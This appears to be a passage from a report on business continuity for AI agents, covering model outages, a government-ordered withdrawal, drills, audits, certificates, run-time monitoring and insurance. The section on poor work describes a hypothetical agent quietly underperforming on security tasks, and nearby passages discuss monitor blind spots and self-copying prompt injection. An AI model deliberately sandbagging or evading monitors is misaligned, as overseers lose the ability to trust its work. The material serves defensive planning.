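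The last step is to add up the firm's exposure to each supplier. A model that drafts documents, answers customers and helps programmers may not be critical in any one role, but losing it would disrupt all three at once. Shelby recommends connecting applications to models through a common layer such as a gateway, but Kim's data suggest that such a layer does not make a firm prepare earlier. Projects that already had one switched from the old model after its shutdown 70% of the time, compared with 72% for projects without one. Projects with a common layer also changed more code, a median of 20 added lines against 8, perhaps because they were more complex.

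### Three agents at an invented company

Suppose a company uses three agents to run payroll software, and all three use the newest model from one supplier. The first agent writes code. The second sorts 200 security alerts an hour, day and night, and passes the serious ones to human analysts. The third deploys changes to the live system.

The company decides that every alert must get a first decision within two hours. It puts the alert agent in Tier 2 because the company has kept a set of filtering rules and has four analysts on every shift. The deployment agent is also in Tier 2, since engineers can still release changes by hand. The coding agent is in Tier 4 for new features but Tier 2 for urgent repairs.

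| Agent | Three-hour outage | Nineteen-day withdrawal | Month of unnoticed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Wait, with engineers making urgent repairs | Use an older model | Stop merging its work and recheck the month's changes |
| Sorts alerts | Switch to another supplier's model | Use an older model, or rules and analysts | Replace the agent and sort the old alerts again |
| Deploys changes | Stop safely | Release urgent changes by hand | Stop it and restore a known-good state |

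Without a fallback, every alert that arrived in the first hour of a three-hour outage would wait more than two hours, so about 200 alerts would breach the tolerance. Automatic failover to another supplier would avoid this if the two suppliers did not share the failed infrastructure. The four analysts could also sort the alerts by hand. At 30 alerts an hour each, they would sort 120 an hour, and no alert would wait more than about 72 minutes before the agent returned. But while they were sorting, nobody would investigate the serious alerts.

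Most deployments can wait three hours, so the deployment agent should stop. Stopping safely takes preparation, because the agent may be halfway through a change when it loses its model. Ordinary software has to finish or undo that change, cancel the agent's scheduled jobs and block its credentials. Many firms have not prepared for this. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) takes its headline figure from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software.

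If the analysts worked alone during a nineteen-day withdrawal, they would fall behind by 80 alerts an hour, and after three hours any new alert would wait two hours. If the order covered only the newest model, as in June, the company could switch the alert and coding agents to an older one. If it covered every model the company was allowed to use, the company would need the filtering rules. Rules that safely closed 60% of alerts would leave 80 an hour, which the analysts could sort in two thirds of their time.

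The company could not stop deployments for nineteen days, because security updates would pile up. If a manual release takes two hours of an engineer's time and the agent normally makes ten a day, doing them all by hand would take 20 hours of work a day. Three urgent releases would take six hours, so the company needs to decide in advance which changes count as urgent.

Errors that go unnoticed for a month take the most work to correct. By then the alert agent has sorted 144,000 alerts, and four analysts working around the clock would need 50 days to sort them again. Another model could do it much faster but might miss some of the same attacks. A better plan would use the rules and the second model to narrow the list, and have analysts check the most sensitive systems.

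The company could notice much sooner by planting harmless test attacks among the real alerts. Suppose it plants 200 a day, the agent normally catches 90%, and the company raises an alarm when the agent misses 30 or more. If results vary independently, a false alarm will occur about once every two months. If the catch rate falls to 80%, the alarm will go off on 97% of days. If the rate falls only to 87%, the alarm will go off about once every four days, and staff could easily dismiss those alarms as bad luck.

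To detect the larger fall as reliably within two hours, the company would need to run 200 tests alongside only 400 real alerts. A more realistic approach would be to keep the two-hour tolerance for downtime and set a separate one-day tolerance for a serious fall in accuracy.

Undoing a month of the other two agents' work would remove good changes along with bad ones. The company would do better to retest the coding agent's changes and undo only the faulty ones. A known-good copy of the live system's settings would let engineers find and reverse the deployment agent's mistakes. But if the company keeps backups for only 14 days, every copy may already contain the errors.

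### Drills without the agent

A plan like this can fail because of a missing password or a retired set of rules, so staff need to practise it. In the simplest drill, the company blocks the alert agent's access for three hours on a working day and measures how long alerts wait. KPMG (2026), which advises banks on such risks, surveyed 150 UK banking executives and found that 93% believed they could keep operating through a large AI disruption. But 26% had never tested the failure of an AI system, and 47% had tested it only once.

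The most detailed account of such preparations comes from Gene Kim, who writes books on running computer systems reliably. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, he had built a personal archive of screenshots, videos and meetings, run by several agents that depended on Fable 5. On 11 June he heard that the model would become unavailable in ten days. He planned to have Fable document the system, then give a new session of the weaker Opus model only the code and documentation to see whether it could take over. The government's order cut off Fable a day later.

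Most of the failures that followed were silent. Log entries still named Fable after Opus had taken over, and a dashboard stayed green. Gene Kim switched off the agents' timers, but one scheduled job still ran at three in the morning. Opus also refused to use the system's main tool in the normal way because an outdated help message said a command did not exist. Fable had checked the source code and ignored the message. Kim recovered within hours, after finding nearly finished documentation that Fable had written but never saved in the project. Two new Opus sessions then stabilised the system using only those documents.

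This is one person's story about a personal project, but his planned drill would probably have exposed the bad help message and the missing documentation. When he later tried OpenAI's Codex, his instructions carried over with almost no effort, so switching products may be easier than many users assume.

During a drill, staff should check the answers as well as the status page. Kim's study of retired models found silent failures in 8% of the genuine replacements checked by hand. One program for identifying dog breeds kept running after its model was no longer available, but labeled every dog a golden retriever.

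In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) simulated 750 switches between suppliers to test whether the second model could still use what the user had said earlier. It could in 99.2% of cases when their software forwarded the whole conversation, and almost never when it sent only the latest message. This comparison favors their employer, Metriqual, which makes software that forwards the whole conversation. The existing gateway LiteLLM would normally preserve the conversation too, because they say it forwards the identical request, and chat requests normally include the whole conversation. Their load test is more useful because it shows that, with 100 conversations running at once, repeated retries locked the system out of the backup supplier. A drill with a single request can miss this kind of failure.

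### Replaying old work and restoring old states

A company can also test a substitute model on past work. It might run 1,000 old alerts through the model without letting it act, then compare the results with what investigators later established, rather than with the original agent's decisions.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test at the software company Verint, where the model behind a product that answers 5.3 million questions a month was about to be retired. The team first rejected two models that could not reliably produce the required format, then compared the rest on accuracy, refusals, style and speed. On the company's own test questions, even the best automatic grader accepted about 38% of wrong answers, so people graded a sample and the team used those grades to correct the automatic scores.

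Verint's main choice, a small open-weight model, was more accurate, cheaper and faster than the old model. The old instructions also worked surprisingly well on the new models. An agent that takes dozens of actions is harder to replace than a system that answers questions from supplied documents. A replay cannot show how a substitute would respond to the results of its own actions. To test this, the company needs an isolated copy of its systems.

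Engineers can use the same isolated copy to practise recovery. They restore the live system from a backup made before a chosen date, check that payroll calculations are correct, and record how long the work took and which newer records they lost. They should sometimes choose a date more than a month back, since errors can go unnoticed for that long.

### How far to trust the framework

Shelby offers three invented examples and no trial data, so it is unknown whether firms that use his method recover faster. The method is plausible because its parts are familiar from other kinds of computer failure. Regulators are also taking a similar approach. The OCC's guidance tells examiners to consider whether a bank can contain an agent's failure and recover from it while critical work continues, although the guidance creates no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues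 Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

The framework is weak in giving each component a single tier, even when some of its failures are harder to recover from than others. The payroll company's alert agent was easy to replace for three hours but hard to correct after a month of errors. Firms would do better to assign each component a tier for each kind of failure. The tiers also don't account for what an attacker could reach, so Cline's bug-sorting agent would have been in Tier 4, with only ordinary monitoring. Shelby acknowledges that he covers AI mainly as a dependency and only briefly as a threat.

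Maintaining fallbacks takes a lot of staff time. If the payroll company drills each of its three agents every quarter and each drill takes 30 hours of staff time, it will spend 360 hours a year, or 45 working days, before fixing anything the drills reveal. It also has to repeat its replay tests whenever a model changes, and a supplier may change a model without telling customers. A small firm might reasonably drill only the alert agent and accept delays elsewhere.

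Experience with retired models suggests that many developers will put this work off. Kim estimates that 82% of replacements came after the old model shut down, even though suppliers usually give at least two months' notice. Only 40% of the late changes were repairs to a working product, and many public projects have few users, so the 82% is not an estimate of how many programs broke. Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice about one service, only 13% of replacements were late, compared with 89% for Anthropic's models, which had two to four months' notice. The OpenAI change required more rewriting, though, which may also have encouraged developers to start early.

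Even a firm that does all this work cannot see its sector's shared exposure, a problem that Shelby leaves to regulators. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a voluntary 2026 exercise in which large financial firms work through the failure of a cloud provider, with findings due in summer 2027. The 2027 test will add threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), but its announced focus is cyberattacks and the disruption they cause, rather than many firms losing the same model at once.

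## Audits, certification, monitoring and insurance for agents

A customer can rehearse losing an agent, but it cannot check for itself how the supplier controls its models. Outside auditors may soon do some of that checking. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that uses President Trump's new term for AI. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

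### What the auditors will examine

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

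The companies must hire the auditor by 31 December, but they have until 31 January to put "minimum internal standards" in place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor who starts on 2 January may therefore work for four weeks without finished standards. If each company writes its own standards, two companies could both pass the audit with quite different practices.

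Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Neither Mascellino's account nor Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions any qualifications for auditors or any duty to publish their findings. The White House left a similar gap in 2023, when seven companies made voluntary pledges to President Biden. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some of those pledges called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing.

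The agreement has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open. The agreement could gain some force through the courts. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. In a case like that, an auditor's written warning would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs.

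None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, appears to cover outages, the supplier's own suppliers, or customers' ability to carry on without a model. A company could therefore satisfy its auditor while running all its models in one building. Amazon and Microsoft, whose clouds run many other companies' agents, are not among the six signatories. British and EU financial regulators can ask designated suppliers about such dependencies, but they have not designated any specialist AI developer.

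Finding auditors everyone trusts will also be hard. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate of more than 500 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, few if any of them accredited by the national accreditation body. It argues that such firms have too little money at stake when they are wrong.

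Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Such a body could set a common standard for auditors, but it would still have to keep up with the technology. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko).

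### What a certificate attests

A certificate may cover how an organisation manages AI, one version of a product, or how an agent behaves under test. Buyers can easily mistake one for another.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. It requires the organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, control changes and correct failures. An outside certifier interviews staff and reads records, then issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. Anthropic has been certified since January 2025. Certification did not prevent the faults that made Claude's answers worse later that year and again in spring 2026, although Anthropic's published investigations are the sort of corrective work the standard calls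 for.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers products, including software that customers install. From December 2027, makers will have to design products securely, keep essential functions available after an attack, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting, giving a first warning within 24 hours. For most products, makers assess compliance themselves.

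An installed coding agent would probably count as a product under the act. The act also covers online services that the maker designed and the product needs to work, so if an agent runs on its maker's own model, the act would probably cover that model too. If the agent calls another company's model, the agent's maker must choose and check its components carefully, but the act may place no direct duties on the model's supplier.

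AIUC-1 is a standard specifically for agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose staff led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Certifiers review a company's safeguards, and testers attack the agent at least every three months to see how it behaves. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that certificates and insurance belong together.

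The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not certify agents, but in February 2026 it started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, the protocols through which agents connect, and research on their security and identity. It has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, and plans separate versions for single agents and teams of agents. Private companies do not have to follow this guidance unless a contract with a customer or insurer requires it. The catalogue already includes contingency planning, so it is a better starting point for continuity checks than the White House accord.

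| | What it mainly covers | When the underlying model changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management process | The certificate stays valid if the organisation manages the change properly |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A product version and the maker's handling of flaws | The maker reassesses the product if the change is "substantial" |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards, and behaviour under test | The next round of tests covers the new model |
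| NIST's agent work | Guidance, with no certificate | Whoever adopts the guidance decides |

If a model changes on a random day, the next quarterly test is about six and a half weeks away on average, and the next annual audit about six months. The three changes that damaged Claude Code in spring 2026 came within six weeks, so all of them could have fallen between two quarterly tests. A company could retest after every model change, but only if it knew about each one. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* makes the related point that any form of assurance is hard to enforce because customers don't control hidden dependencies or the integrations that suppliers keep updating.

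### Watching agents at work

Run-time monitoring covers the gaps between tests by tracking what an agent does in use. Suppose an agent maintains a company's customer database. A separate program logs each action, including the time, the agent's identity, the model version, the command, the result and any human approval. The program also enforces limits, such as no more than 20 deletions an hour. If the agent attempts a 21st deletion within an hour, the program blocks the command, pauses the agent and alerts an engineer, who can either let the agent continue or cancel its credentials.

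A log that the agent cannot edit helps people reconstruct an incident but doesn't prevent one. A limit can prevent only the kinds of harm that somebody has anticipated. The limit on deletions, for example, would not stop the agent from putting the wrong address in a thousand records. An alert comes too late for an action that takes seconds, such as deleting a whole environment, so companies also need the permission controls that Amazon's Kiro lacked.

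Some companies have a second AI model read the log and flag suspicious behaviour that no fixed rule describes. Because harmful actions are rare, most of the alerts can be false. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day and ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which nine are real. At two minutes each, staff would need almost 34 hours a day to read them. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the alerts to 109 and the reading time to under four hours, but the monitor would probably miss more harmful actions. A monitor that runs on a model similar to the agent's may also overlook the agent's mistakes.

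### Poor work that monitors can miss

An agent that quietly does poor work is harder to monitor than one that runs a forbidden command. Suppose an agent completes 80% of a company's programming tasks but only 70% of equally hard tasks that the instructions describe as security work, and does not disclose the difference. It breaks no rule, so it triggers no limits or alerts.

A second model reading the log could also miss the problem, because a deliberately poor attempt can look like an unintended failure. The agent in this example fails a fifth of its ordinary tasks, so one more failure is not suspicious by itself.

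The company could look for the gap by giving the agent matched tasks that differ only in how the instructions describe the work, but it would need many of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 300 tasks of each kind, if the results are independent. Few companies have that many comparable tasks with known answers.

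A company that relies on an agent for security work should test some of the agent's results as well as watch for bad behaviour. If an agent searches code for flaws and reports none, the code may be clean or the agent may have searched badly, and the log could look much the same in both cases.

### Three ways to get many claims at once

Insurers also need logs. If a policy excludes losses caused by a model supplier, someone has to establish after an incident whether the supplier's model or the customer's own software was at fault. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that these exclusions can't be enforced without suitable logs.

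The paper's main concern is accumulation, the insurance term for many losses from a common source. A single point of failure is the simplest case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments in the paper's figures, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents use. A widely used application can also be a single point of failure on a smaller scale. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that affected every agent on the platform and could have leaked customer data.

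Losses can be correlated even without a common supplier, for example after a court ruling on liability. According to the paper, unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. The paper also lists weaknesses shared by the whole technology as a source of such losses, such as one that lets a prompt injection copy itself from agent to agent.

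Systemic losses come from the way agents interact. Two companies' purchasing agents, for example, might keep reacting to each other until prices or orders move far from what their owners intended. This could happen even if each agent passed its own tests. The paper estimates that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

The distinction helps an insurer decide what to ask for. Spreading customers across suppliers reduces the first kind of loss, but not losses from a court ruling. For systemic losses, the insurer needs to ask for tests that run many agents at once, and perhaps for circuit breakers that slow traffic between companies.

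The paper is fairly reassuring about outages, arguing that most application developers keep a backup provider ready to take over. It gives no figure for this, and an untested backup should not earn a company much of an insurance discount.

### A thousand insured firms

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms. Each has a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year and pays a premium of $15,000. The insurer collects $15 million and expects ten claims, costing $10 million.

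If the claims are independent, the total stays close to ten. In 199 years out of 200, the insurer will receive no more than 19 claims. It can pay for a year with 19 claims from its premiums and $4 million of reserves.

Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use one model supplier and that every claim comes from a failure at that supplier. Each firm's risk is still 1%, and the insurer still averages ten claims a year. But it receives no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other year, when it owes $1 billion, or nearly 67 years of premiums.

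In practice, only part of the risk would come from the supplier. In one case in the table, a tenth of it does, so a supplier failure hits every firm once in a thousand years on average.

| Share of each firm's risk that comes from the supplier | Average claims a year | Worst year in 200 | Yearly chance of 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 19 claims | Practically zero |
| One tenth | 10 | 18 claims | 1 in 1,000 |
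| All | 10 | 1,000 claims | 1 in 100 |

The middle row is the most difficult case for insurers. British and EU rules require them to hold enough capital to cover annual losses so large that they should occur only once in 200 years. By that measure, an insurer whose customers share a hidden supplier looks slightly safer than one whose customers are independent, because the supplier's failure is too rare to affect the result. The paper therefore recommends working through specific catastrophes and estimating the largest probable loss from each.

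The insurer could reduce its $1 billion exposure to $100 million by paying no more than $100,000 per firm for a supplier's failure, or it could exclude supplier failures altogether. Either way, its customers would bear the losses it no longer covers. It could also limit how many of its customers use any one supplier, though this is difficult when three suppliers have most of the market.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

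According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026 was "silent", meaning it came from ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have not priced this risk, and their customers do not know whether a claim will succeed. The paper also cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

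Some insurers have responded with exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has drafted a far broader exclusion, under which some policies for directors and professionals would not cover any actual or alleged use of AI. As agents spread through ordinary office software, an exclusion that broad could apply to almost any claim against a company.

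According to the paper, insurers that cover agents limit their exposure to many claims from a single event mainly by excluding large outages at model suppliers and capping policies in the tens of millions of dollars. A company that bought insurance to protect against such an outage could therefore find that its policy excludes it.

General cyber insurance has gaps as well. Policies often cover lost income when a technology supplier fails, but commonly only after a waiting period of eight to twelve hours. Claude's main outage on 3 September lasted less than three hours, too short to qualify under such policies. The withdrawal of Fable 5 outlasted the waiting period, but many policies exclude losses from government orders.

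A few insurers sell cover for AI that works badly. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay when a system falls short of its promised performance. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a similar product with insurers at Lloyd's. It could pay, for example, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. This is the closest product on sale to insurance against silent degradation, but the customer has to measure performance well enough to prove the drop.

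The paper predicts that insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they pool their data and agree on standards. It also predicts that they will make agents safer, because insurers that have to pay for accidents have a reason to inspect their customers carefully. Several of the paper's contributors work for insurers and brokers, so they have an interest in this outcome, but there is a precedent for it. American insurers helped to found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the fire risks of electricity, and its mark became a test of whether equipment was insurable.

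Agents are harder to insure than electrical equipment because they change so quickly. The paper estimates that the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. Insurers also don't always have an incentive to favour openness. The paper acknowledges evidence that they have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits, and it recommends that governments require disclosure of severe incidents.

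Private insurers could not cover the largest disasters. According to the paper, their capacity is in the low tens of billions of dollars, and governments would probably backstop anything much bigger. The paper also describes the risk that insurers might withdraw abruptly after a disaster. When insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, major construction projects froze and airlines grounded aircraft until governments stepped in.

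### Which tool helps with which failure

| Failure | Audits and certificates | Run-time monitoring | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier outage | Could find shared dependencies, if these are in scope | Detects it within minutes and can start failover | Pays if the outage exceeds the waiting period and the policy does not exclude it |
| Withdrawal by government order | Little help | Detects it at once but cannot restore access | Often excludes it |
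| Harmful action by an agent | Can find missing limits beforehand | Can block it or contain the damage | May pay, unless the policy excludes AI |
| Silent degradation | Can miss a fall between tests | Detects it only if someone also tests the quality of the work | A few policies pay, with proof |
| Losses at many firms together | Could find a common weakness | Shows each firm only its own part | Pays up to a low limit, or not at all |

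A company with a limited budget should usually start with monitoring. Unlike audits, certification and insurance, monitoring lets the company intervene while an agent is doing damage. The other three also depend on monitoring records. An auditor needs logs to check that the controls work, and a customer needs them to prove an insurance claim. Insurance makes more sense for losses that money can repair, such as refunds and legal costs, than for the failure of a hospital's booking system, which must be restored long before a payout arrives.
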